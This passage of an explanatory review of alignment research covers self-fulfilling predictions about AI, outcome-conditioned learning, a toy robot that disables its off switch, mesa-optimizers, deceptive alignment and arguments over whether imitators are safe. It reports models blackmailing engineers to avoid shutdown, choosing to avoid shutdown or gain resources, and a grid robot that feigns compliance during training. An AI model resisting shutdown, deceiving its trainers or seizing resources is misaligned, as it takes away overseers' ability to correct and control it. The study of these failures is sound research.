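They found a similar effect in a simulated news service, where each recommendation changed what users liked and how often they returned. Selection made the recommender more accurate but also made users' interests shift faster and further. The extra shift appeared only once accuracy passed 60%. Moving the learners between separate copies of their environment, so that they didn't benefit from their own influence, greatly reduced steering in the simple tests but didn't work well in the news service.

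The steering predictors in the number-guessing test had no plan, since each consisted of two adjustable numbers. Selection favored predictors that influenced the data, much as reinforcement learning favors disabling the switch because that gets the coffee robot more coffee. Similar conditions exist for language models, because developers train new models on text that includes writing about earlier ones and choose which versions to keep. We can't tell from these small simulations how strong the effect would be in language models.

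### Evidence from base models

Text about AI is one way predictions could become self-fulfilling. It ranges from films about killer computers to research papers on scheming and reward hacking, and a model asked to play an AI assistant may draw on all of it. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, though the training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

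Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training text about AI affects how base models behave. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents (about 1% of the total) about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

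The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. The "misaligned" action, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, was always one that would help with many goals. About two-thirds of the scenarios had matching synthetic documents.

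| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text showed no preference for misaligned actions. The documents about bad behavior had a small effect. Those about good behavior had a much larger one, and only their effect extended to the other questions. Tice and colleagues trained only one model under each condition, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

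The experiment is good evidence that base models copy tendencies from descriptions of AI. It doesn't test whether a model works out that survival would help it with a goal, because the scenarios didn't separately vary how useful the misaligned option was.

Marks and colleagues tested a base model for signs of a preference. They wrote messages in which a person offers to flip a coin to decide which of two tasks the AI will do. In one version, heads meant solving a dice problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, which it avoids. The base model then continued the person's message, including the result of the flip.

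Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, and it favored its preferred task across 50 variations. Its base model usually gave each result about a 50% chance, so post-training seems to have produced the bias. But the researchers chose the tasks to fit the finished assistant's preferences, so the test would miss any different preferences in the base model.

There is less evidence about planning in base models. Conjecture's essay describes GPT being told that it is a desperate smuggler and working out whom to contact, how to pay a bribe and how to get a visa. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 base model continued a story in which a man secretly wants the same job as a former colleague and gives her a lukewarm reference. These examples show that base models can write about characters who pursue goals indirectly, but not that the models could carry out such plans.

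None of these tests has a base model act over many steps and then blocks its route. Arghal and colleagues ran such a test by putting a locked door in front of a language model, but that model had been through post-training. Tice and colleagues note that their own models lacked the skills for longer tasks with tools. It is therefore much less clear whether a capable base model would keep pursuing an outcome when its route is blocked than whether it can describe someone doing so.

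### Pretraining's influence on finished assistants

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, first on example responses and then on a fixed set of preference pairs. Neither stage used a scalar reward. They then tested the models with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior. The model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining also included text about well-behaved AI.

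The documents about badly behaved AI had a less predictable effect. After the further training, the model given them throughout pretraining chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to remove later. But some models given the documents only near the end of pretraining stayed more misaligned.

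Anthropic has studied the influence of pretraining on much larger models. In 2025, it reported that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for this behavior in Claude 4:

- Safety training had accidentally encouraged it.
- It was a side effect of other training, such as training for coding or mathematics.
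- Safety training hadn't covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned from pretraining.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the third explanation was largely responsible. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, while the scenarios gave the model tools and let it act alone. The researchers think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

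They also trained base models on synthetic stories about AI systems that behaved well, followed by ordinary chat examples. The stories reduced misaligned behavior even though they weren't specifically about blackmail or the other situations in the tests. A larger set of documents, which combined stories with descriptions of the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

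This is strong evidence that pretraining-style text can change how a finished assistant behaves, but weaker evidence about where the blackmail came from, because a new influence can suppress a behavior that had some other cause. Kutasov and colleagues also argue against the first two explanations on the grounds that reinforcement learning made their test models safer. But they chose training tasks for that experiment that targeted harmlessness, so the result provides little evidence about whether rewards for coding or mathematics had contributed to the blackmail.

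Models that chose blackmail often gave an instrumental reason. In one transcript, the model reasoned that being decommissioned would stop it from serving American interests, which it described as its primary goal. Stories about AI contain both this kind of reasoning and the behavior it leads to, so a model could have copied both. Researchers could test this by using a scenario in which a replacement system would pursue the same goal equally well. A model reasoning from the goal would then have less reason to resist, while one following a familiar plot might resist anyway.

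## Asking a learned model for actions that lead to a chosen outcome

Conditioning on an outcome means asking a learned model which actions are likely given that a chosen result occurs. For example, a model trained on the coffee logs predicts that a driver will disable the off switch 20% of the time. If a user starts the log with a line recording that the coffee arrived, the model instead predicts the actions of drivers who got their coffee. If a program then makes the robot carry out whatever the model predicts, the robot acts on a request for coffee, although the model is still only predicting.

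### The probability of an action given an outcome

For an action $a$ in situation $s$ and an outcome $o$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(a \mid s, o) = P(a \mid s)\;\frac{P(o \mid s, a)}{P(o \mid s)}.$$

The first factor is the habit in the recordings. The fraction compares how often the outcome follows this action with how often it occurs overall, so actions that make the outcome more likely gain probability. In the 100 recorded runs, coffee arrived 60 times, and the driver had disabled the switch in 20 of those:

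$$P(\text{disable} \mid \text{coffee}) = 0.2 \times \frac{1}{0.6} = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The goal of getting coffee comes from the user's request, not from the model, and so does part of the instrumental drive to disable the switch. If the user asked for a shutdown instead, the robot would never disable the switch, because every recorded shutdown came after the robot walked past it without disabling it. Suppose the recordings also cover a switch that is visibly dead, which drivers disabled at the same 20% rate. Coffee then arrives whatever the driver does, so the fraction equals 1 and the rate stays at 20%. Of the original 33%, then, 20 points are copied from the drivers' habits, and the other 13 appear only when the switch could stop the coffee from arriving.

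A more specific request can remove the drive to disable the switch. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same formula but conditions on several quantities at once. If the user asks for coffee and an intact switch, the robot never disables the switch, though it delivers coffee only half the time.

### Networks that take outcomes as commands

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed giving a network a desired reward and a time limit as inputs. The network learns to follow such commands by training on the agent's past behavior. If the agent once collected 7 points in 20 steps, its actions during those steps show how to earn that reward in that time, whatever its goal was. A record of 1,000 steps contains about half a million stretches of consecutive steps that can serve as training examples. The developer can then command more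 reward than the agent has ever earned and hope that the network generalizes.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to the type of network used in language models. It represents each recorded run as a repeating sequence of three items: the reward still to come, the state and the action. The network learns to predict the actions. To use it, a developer enters a high number as the reward still to come, and a program subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives.

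In a small demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained a network on random walks on a graph, with a penalty of 1 for each step spent away from a goal node. When they asked for the highest possible return, the network produced shortest paths. It could not have copied this goal-directed behavior from the random walks, whereas the network that imitated a chess engine could have copied it from play that was already aimed at winning.

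The Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on nine simulated robot tasks, where a score of 100 matches an expert. Plain cloning averaged 46.4, and a strong reinforcement learning method trained on the same recordings averaged 63.9. Cloning only the best runs often did about as well as the Decision Transformer, which suggests that much of its advantage came from imitating successful behavior selectively.

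Goal-conditioned supervised learning replaces the desired reward with a desired state. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, repeat four steps:

1. Give the agent a goal and let it try.
2. Relabel the run with the states it actually reached. A robot sent for coffee that ends up in the mail room has demonstrated how to get to the mail room.
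3. Train the network to imitate the relabeled runs.
4. Collect new runs with the updated network.

The agent starts from scratch, without demonstrations. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the procedure optimizes a lower bound on the probability of reaching the commanded goal.

### Why one round falls short

A robot that disables the switch a third of the time delivers coffee in only

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

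of its runs, although the user asked for coffee every time. In 40 of the 60 successful recordings, the driver walked past the switch and was lucky. The model treats those runs as equally good examples of how to get coffee.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which an agent asked for a certain reward gets much less on average. The agent chooses among three actions, which appear equally often in the recordings it learns from. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another is a gamble that gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. When asked for a reward of 1, the agent takes this gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the recordings with a reward of 1 include the gamble only when it succeeded.

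They also prove that the agent reliably achieves an outcome it has seen if and only if assuming that outcome leaves the probability of every chance event unchanged. The coffee request fails this condition because, among runs in which the agent walked past the switch, assuming that the coffee arrived lowers the probability of a press from one half to zero.

Their remedy, ESPER, groups the recorded runs so that luck does not affect which group a run falls into, then labels each run with its group's average return. In Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, this raised the best average result from 0.8 to 0.99 out of 1. Ideal grouping would separate the coffee runs by what the driver did, labeling them 1 if the driver disabled the switch and 0.5 if the driver walked past. A robot asked for an average of 1 would then disable the switch every time. Correcting for luck makes the robot better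 at its task, but in a single round it also fully instills the instrumental drive to disable the switch.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, bound the gap between the return a user requests and the average return the agent gets:

$$\text{shortfall} \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

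Here $\epsilon$ is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from usual, $\alpha$ is the share of recorded runs that achieved the requested return, and $H$ is the number of steps, each worth at most 1 point. With ten steps and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the shortfall is at most 0.4 points if half the runs achieved the requested return. If only 1% did, the bound is 10.2, which is more than the maximum score, so it guarantees nothing. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also finds that these methods behave best in nearly deterministic environments. It proves that the learned policies change continuously as a deterministic environment becomes slightly random.

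Choosing a different target doesn't always help. Suppose one action succeeds 99% of the time but appears in 1% of the recordings, while another succeeds 1% of the time and appears in the other 99%. Conditioning on success gives each action a probability of one half, because the second action's higher frequency in the recordings exactly offsets its lower success rate.

Even without randomness, the recordings may not contain a complete run worth copying. If one run goes from A to B and another from B to the goal, ordinary reinforcement learning can join them into a route from A to the goal. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned methods can't do this in general. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls this the central limitation of Decision Transformers, though it covers newer variants designed to address it. In one deterministic example with 20 steps,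 fewer than one recorded run in ten billion has a return high enough to point the agent to the better first action.

### Repeated filtering approaches reward maximization

A developer can remove the need to ask for the outcome by training the robot to imitate only the successful runs. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes this as imitation weighted by reward, and lists STaR and ReST among the methods that apply it to a language model's own outputs. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the mix of actions in the successful runs. For the coffee robot, disabling makes up one third of that mix, so more training on the same runs won't raise its share above one third.

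Fresh runs do. The robot now disables the switch in a third of its runs, and all of those succeed, while half of the others fail. Filtering again removes the failures. Because disabling the switch succeeds twice as often as walking past, each round doubles the odds:

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = 2^n \times \frac{0.2}{0.8}$$

| Rounds of filtering and retraining | Odds of disabling the switch | Runs in which the robot disables it | Runs that deliver coffee |
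|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% | 60% |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | 8 to 1 | 89% | 94% |

After ten rounds, the robot disables the switch in 99.6% of runs, close to the 100% that reward maximization yields, because the filter acts as a reward. As with a robot trained on rewards, it can then keep disabling the switch even when the switch no longer works, because training runs with a working switch contain no examples of leaving a dead one alone.

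Developers use filtered imitation alongside rewards. *CUA-Master* (2026) trains agents to operate computers through repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning on runs that a checker has verified. Each round restarts from the same base model and trains on the successes from every round so far. In the coffee example, keeping old successes would slow improvement, giving 42% after two equal rounds instead of 50%. CUA-Master then switches to reinforcement learning, with rewards for completed tasks, to get past a plateau.

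### Contrastive goal-reaching

Conditioning keeps part of the demonstrators' habit. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent that can discard it. One network, the critic, sees a state, an action and a possible future state. It learns to tell whether that future state really came later in the same run or came from a random run. A perfectly trained critic outputs

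$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log \frac{P(g \mid s,a)}{P(g)},$$

where $P(g \mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching state $g$ later, with sooner arrivals counting for more, and $P(g)$ is how common that state is overall. A second network, the policy, learns to choose the actions that the critic scores highest for a given goal. The agent then collects more runs and repeats the process.

If we ignore the weighting by time, then for the goal of delivered coffee the critic scores disabling the switch at $\ln(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$ and walking past at $\ln(0.5/0.6) \approx -0.18$. These scores are the logarithms of the fractions in Bayes' rule. Conditioning multiplies the probability that the drivers took each action by its fraction. This policy instead picks the action with the larger fraction, so it disables the switch every time. If the switch doesn't work, the two actions score equally and the policy doesn't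 favor disabling it.

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used the method to train much deeper networks, without demonstrations or designed rewards. Earlier work typically used two to five layers. Increasing the depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied performance by 2 to 5 on robot-arm tasks and by more than 50 on some simulated humanoid tasks. The method beat five alternatives, including goal-conditioned supervised learning, on eight of ten tasks.

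Performance often rose sharply once the network reached a particular depth. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself toward the target, and with 16 it walked there upright. In a maze where a wall blocked the direct path, a 256-layer agent learned to vault over the wall. This is good evidence of goal-directed behavior, although the agent had trained in that maze, so the wall was not new to it.

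*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) also lets the agent choose its own practice goals, by picking states it has rarely visited. The agent then watches a single demonstration, infers which state the demonstrator was trying to reach, and goes there in its own way. When inferring the goal, it has to account for how hard each state is to reach, because the state a demonstrator visits most often may not be the one she wants.

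The agent earned a larger share of the expert's reward than agents trained with earlier methods. It also did better at imitating experts trained to run, jump or flip, once its goals could include speed as well as position. The approach only works for tasks that a goal state can describe, and the agent needs a simulator to practice in.

An agent that infers its goal from a demonstration could acquire drives that the demonstrator never showed. Suppose the agent has practiced around its off switch and then watches a demonstrator walk past the switch and fetch coffee. An agent trained to copy the demonstrator would leave the switch alone, but one that infers that the goal is coffee would disable it, because that makes getting the coffee more likely.

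### Whether "goal reached" is a reward

In the mathematics, it is. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the critic's score ranks actions exactly as expected return would under the reward

$$r_g(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,P(\text{next state is } g \mid s,a).$$

Their program never computes this reward, which appears only in the analysis. Ghosh and colleagues likewise write their objective as a reward of 1 for ending at the goal and 0 otherwise, and call their method reinforcement learning.

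The critic on its own is a predictor, and a Decision Transformer trained on fixed recordings minimizes an ordinary prediction loss. But the contrastive policy learns to raise a number that scores the consequences of its actions, so it has a scalar reward as defined here. The method only removes the need for a person to design a reward for each task. Training on many goals also doesn't necessarily weaken instrumental drives, since these are useful for many goals.

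### Asking a language model for a strong outcome

A language model's prompt is also a condition. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that predicts text by inferring what state of the world would have produced it. Such a model can infer earlier facts from later events. For example, if someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure is already there today. A user might therefore write the title of a paper that solves a major research problem and have the model supply the rest.

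A model asked for actions that lead to great success may predict that the success came from an unwelcome source. An exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 was probably played by exceptional people, but by 2022 such a game was almost certainly played by a computer. Similarly, a model asked for research far beyond what people could soon produce may predict what an AI would write, and that AI might be trying to manipulate its readers.

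Bayes' rule shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a malicious AI exists and could fake any text, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that people will solve the problem within a year. Given a solution dated next year, the probability that the AI is behind it is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.0001} \approx 91\%.$$

It would be about 0.2% for a modest result that people had an even chance of producing. This can be dangerous even if the model has no goals of its own. The model also needn't be superintelligent, because even a rough imitation of a manipulative AI could do harm.

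The evidence in 2023 was slight. GPT-3.5 ended one article about AI by attributing it to "an AI writer", but its further training may have taught it to describe itself that way. Hubinger and colleagues also suspected that models of the time treated text dated in the future as fiction written in the present. Such a model wouldn't need to work out who could really have solved the problem.

They identify other ways a strong request could go wrong. The model might treat the text as a prompt, a parody, or the product of a simulation run by a future AI. It might also select self-fulfilling predictions, such as a forecast of a bank failure that causes the failure. Training on historical data doesn't determine whether the model will account for the influence of its own predictions.

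Describing a world where advanced AI is unlikely, for example because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make chips, doesn't solve the problem. The user controls only the text the model receives, and an AI that already existed could have faked the report of the disaster. Dividing a project into a chain of short requests doesn't solve it either, because a year's worth of research appearing overnight is even less plausible than the same research done over a year.

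Despite these problems, Hubinger and colleagues considered careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. They recommended asking for no more than the model can deliver. A developer can try increasingly ambitious requests and stop when the answers no longer improve, since going further only raises the chance that the model will predict text from a dangerous author.

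## Could an imitator or predictor contain an agent with its own goals?

A model asked for a strong result may predict the words of a dangerous author. A separate worry is that the network making the predictions might have to learn to plan in order to imitate people well, and might then use that ability to pursue a goal of its own.

### Learned optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for parameters that give a low loss. If the network it produces also runs such a search, that network is a learned optimizer, or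 mesa-optimizer.

A system could show goal-directed behavior without meeting this definition, which depends on how the system works inside. A network might get around obstacles by using learned rules of thumb, without any search. For example, the small networks that imitated steepest descent reached the low point, but this doesn't show that they were searching for it.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training is more likely to produce a search when tasks are varied. Suppose training can supply $P$ bits of optimization, where each bit halves the number of policies still under consideration. Building a search that adds $x$ bits to every task costs $f(x)$, and training spreads what remains over $N$ tasks that each need a different policy. Each task then gets

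$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose $P$ is 1,000 bits, and a search that adds 20 bits to each task uses 400 of them. With ten tasks, each gets 80 bits with the search and 100 without it. With 100 tasks, each gets 26 with the search and 10 without it. The paper calls this a toy model.

Training may also produce a search algorithm, because search can be a compact solution and training tends to favor simple ones. For example, a general method for solving mazes may take less space to describe than every turn in one long maze. People often act as optimizers, so a network trained to imitate them may need the machinery of optimization to predict what they do, and it could then use that machinery itself.

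A network may learn a different objective from the one its developers used to train it. If every door in training is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors might learn to seek red things instead. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that no existing system contained a dangerous learned optimizer, and that the conditions that produce one were poorly understood.

### The case that imitators are safe

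Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not cause human extinction:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did so would accept human extinction.
3. A system that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be easy to tell apart from a human.
4. An advanced imitator will probably be hard to tell apart from a human.

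"Imitation Learning Is Probably Existentially Safe" concludes that anyone who predicts that an advanced imitator would cause human extinction needs a rigorous argument. It rejects six arguments for that prediction, most of which claim that something inside the imitator would take over its behavior.

### A director of attention

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the earliest of the six arguments in 2008. In Cohen and Hutter's version, it runs as follows:

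1. Imitating people means predicting their actions.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to pay attention to.
3. Those decisions must serve the goal of an accurate prediction.
4. Most goals are best served by first gaining control over humanity and its resources.
5. The part of the system that directs attention will realize this and do it.

Cohen and Hutter doubt the fourth step because making one accurate prediction is a short-term goal. They object mainly to the fifth. To seize resources, the director would have to believe that its choices affect the outside world. But all its experience fits the simpler belief that its choices affect only the current calculation, which ends when the prediction comes out.

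The director may know a great deal about Earth, including what the computer it runs on actually does. To compare plans, the director would also need to work out how its other possible choices would change Earth, which adds complexity without improving its predictions.

This reply is weaker if developers keep training a system on data that its earlier outputs influenced, because believing that its choices affect the world would then help it predict that data.

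### Beings who broadcast the data

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, suggested in 2016 that a predictor might give weight to the strange hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data. These beings would send data that match human behavior, hoping that some predictor will come to rely on their broadcasts. At a well-chosen moment, they would broadcast a "mistake" that leads to an AI serving their interests.

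Cohen and Hutter don't think this explanation is simple enough to take seriously. They argue that the beings would have to produce human behavior by chance while sampling from worlds that are important and exploitable. A predictor could explain the data more simply by assuming it came from such a world, without the beings. Christiano himself thinks his argument may be correct but doesn't consider it likely.

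### Optimal behavior as the simpler explanation

In 2019 the AI researcher David Krueger argued that "achieve X" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". An imitator might therefore model some human actions as the best way to achieve X. In a similar situation, it would do whatever achieves X best, which could include taking control of humanity to ensure success.

Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever acted like that, so the data count heavily against the simpler idea. The coffee robot's recordings show how heavily. Compare a model in which drivers disable the switch 20% of the time with one in which they choose the surest route to coffee 99% of the time. For the 100 recorded runs, the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities is

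$$\log_2 \frac{0.2^{20}\times 0.8^{80}}{0.99^{20}\times 0.01^{80}} \approx 460.$$

If each extra bit of description halves a model's prior probability, the near-optimal model would have to be 460 bits shorter to make up for this.

Cohen and Hutter also think the imitator is unlikely to use the optimal explanation only in the few situations where people happened to act optimally, because a model that treats people as perfect planners in a few situations and as human in the rest is more complicated than one that treats them as human throughout.

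However, training a neural network doesn't compare every explanation of the data at once. The network might first learn to plan and only later learn the limits of human planning. In between, it could plan in ways no person would. That would matter most if developers used the network before it had learned those limits, or in situations that the data barely cover.

### A story that the model continues

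In a 2022 short story, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that a model could come to treat its own recent text as the origin story of a superintelligent AI. The model would then continue the story, in which the AI takes over and humanity dies out. Branwen presents this as plausible enough to discuss but doesn't claim it is likely.

Cohen and Hutter think a model would make this mistake only if someone gave it the opening of such a story. Even then, it would be imitating a human author, who can describe a takeover but doesn't know how to carry one out. This is a good reply to the worry about extinction, but it doesn't rule out lesser harms that don't take superhuman skill, such as blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude models blackmailed engineers largely because they reverted to patterns from pretraining.

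### A planning subroutine

Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system that can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal contains the ability to do such planning. He concluded that the planning subroutine will take control of humans, because that is the best way to reach its goal.

Cohen and Hutter say that this confuses human planning, which is fairly good but somewhat lazy, with planning that would use every available resource. They say that simulating people doesn't require the second kind.

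They also distinguish making a plan from carrying it out. A planner needs a goal, a set of available actions and a model of what those actions do. Suppose an imitator simulates someone planning to build computers by sending emails and paying suppliers. The simulated planner may output the right keystrokes, but nobody receives an email unless another part of the system sends it.

Simulating a person's planning never requires giving the planner actions like "write these values into this computer's memory". If those were the available actions, a plan could take effect as soon as the planner produced it.

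This reply gives a good reason to doubt that a planner inside an imitator would act on its own behalf. But the whole system could still be goal-directed, since a program could carry out the plans of whichever person the imitator is simulating.

### Deceptive alignment

The sixth argument comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who describe a learned optimizer that behaves well in training so that training won't change its goal. In their example, a robot makes five runs across a grid. Its developers want it to reach corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. They can modify it only after the first two runs.

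If the robot goes to B on the first run, its developers change its goal, and it reaches B once in total. If it goes to A twice, they leave it alone, and it reaches B in the remaining three runs. Hubinger and colleagues call this strategy deceptive alignment and give three conditions for it:

- The system has a goal that extends beyond the next change to its parameters.
- It knows that training is selecting it for some objective, and has an idea of what that objective is.
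- It expects the threat of modification to end.

They also suggest that the hidden goal could "crystallize". Once the system cooperates fully, its goal no longer affects its outputs in training, so training would do little to change it.

Cohen and Hutter apply the argument to an imitator that copies people perfectly in training and pursues its own goal afterwards. They point out that the original examples involve reinforcement learning, although Hubinger thinks the argument covers any kind of training. They then reject two steps in the argument.

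The first is that the hidden agent would naturally come to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, and that its choices now affect what it can do after training. But an agent that helps with a prediction needs to understand only the current calculation, and can do that without thinking of itself as something that survives the next update.

The second is that the agent could protect itself from training. Part of the network must predict what a person would do, and the agent's only useful job in training is to approve that prediction. Cohen and Hutter point out that this job takes no intelligence. They expect training to replace the agent with something that always approves, or to use its parameters for something more useful. If the agent shares parameters with the predictor, they expect its abilities to fade, much as a network would get worse at identifying music if its training switched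 entirely to images.

A simple model shows what this reply depends on. Let $g$ be the probability that the agent approves the prediction during training. The predictor gives the recorded action probability $q$, and the agent's own plan gives it a lower probability $d$. The loss is then

$$L = -\log\big(gq+(1-g)d\big).$$

If a parameter $\varphi$ sets $g$ through the usual S-shaped curve, the gradient is

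$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \varphi} = -\frac{(q-d)\,g(1-g)}{gq+(1-g)d}.$$

Training raises $g$, but the gradient shrinks to zero as $g$ approaches 1. In this model, training stops changing the agent once it has learned to cooperate, just as it stops changing the coffee robot's habit once the switch no longer works.

The pressure to remove the agent must therefore come from somewhere else, such as a penalty on complexity or a better use for the same parameters. Both are plausible in real networks, but how quickly they would remove an idle agent would have to be tested. Cohen and Hutter say that this reply depends on the network's design and isn't conclusive. Their doubts about how such an agent would arise don't depend on the design in the same way.

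### What human data say about power

Critics of the main argument point out that no one has ever been able to take control of humanity, so history gives little evidence of what a person with that ability would do. Many people do seek wealth and influence when they can get them.

The objection weakens the claim that an imitator wouldn't take control more than it weakens the claim that an imitator wouldn't cause extinction, because even a ruthless person usually wants other people to exist. But imitators might be safe mainly because they are no more capable than humans, and that protection could disappear.

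*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains how an AI that imitates people could become more capable than any of them. An imitator learns from the writing of many people, so it can draw on more knowledge than any one of them has. It can also use fast search programs and run as millions of copies that exchange information quickly. Each copy might act much as a person would, but the group could have abilities that no person in the data had.

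Cohen is an author of both papers, but this one stresses that imitators can learn self-preservation and deception from people. The two positions are compatible because a system can deceive its users or resist shutdown without causing extinction.

### Whether imitation can stay pure

An engineer who spends a year on a project becomes better at it. A language model with fixed parameters can use what is in its current text, but it doesn't change in the same lasting way. In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that imitation can't produce this kind of learning. If developers add a program that keeps gathering data and updating the parameters, the new learning comes from that program.

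The result depends on what the program trains for. If it rewards the coffee robot for getting coffee, for example, the robot will abandon the drivers' habits, and Cohen and Hutter's argument will no longer apply to it. Byrnes's opponents think that better methods could imitate people over long periods, including the way they learn. If Byrnes is right, developers who want a system that keeps improving will have to train it on something other than imitation.

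### An imitator that asks when unsure

A system can keep learning and remain an imitator if all its new lessons come from the demonstrator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed one that begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a prior probability for each. At every step, it does the following:

1. It updates the models' probabilities using the actions the demonstrator has chosen so far.
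2. It keeps the leading models. Going down the ranking, a model qualifies if it has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the models above it.
3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives it.
4. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to act.

Suppose three leading models put the probability that a driver disables the switch at 10%, 20% and 40%. The lowest probability of disabling it is 10%, and the lowest probability of walking past is 60%. The robot therefore disables the switch on its own 10% of the time, walks past 60% of the time and asks the driver the other 30%.

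As long as the true model is among the leading models, the robot is never more likely to take an action without asking than the driver is to take it. If the robot asks with probability $\theta$, the total chance of any action is at most $1+\theta$ times the driver's. Cohen and colleagues prove that the robot asks less often over time, so the excess accumulates slowly.

Their main theorem says that events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. For an event with a very small probability $p$ under the demonstrator, the bound over $t$ steps is roughly

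$$\frac{t^2 s}{(\ln (1/p))^3}, \qquad s = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $w$ is the true model's prior probability. The bound covers only cases where the true model stays among the leaders, which happens with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$.

The bound shrinks very slowly as $p$ falls. With two actions, 100 steps, $w = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, it drops below 1 only if the demonstrator's chance of causing the event is less than about 1 in $10^{7400}$. The theorem therefore supports a principle more than it provides a usable safety margin. However, an event the demonstrator would never cause still has zero probability under the imitator while the true model is a leader.

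The method did much better in a simulation than the bound suggests. An imitator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. It chose among about half a million models of the agent it was copying. Clients would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

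This design also offers some protection against a model with a hidden plan. Suppose one of the leading models, like Christiano's broadcasting beings, predicts the demonstrator perfectly until it predicts a harmful action. If the true model is also among the leading models, their predictions will differ at that point, and the imitator will ask the demonstrator instead of acting.

The protection depends on the true model being on the list, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many real settings. Developers must also choose $\alpha$ without knowing $w$. If they approximate the calculation with a neural network, the theorem doesn't rule out a learned optimizer inside that network.

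### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain data rather than imitate people. One part would generate theories about the data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. The system would consider several theories at once so that it could report its uncertainty. Developers could use it for research, or as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the probability of harm is too high.

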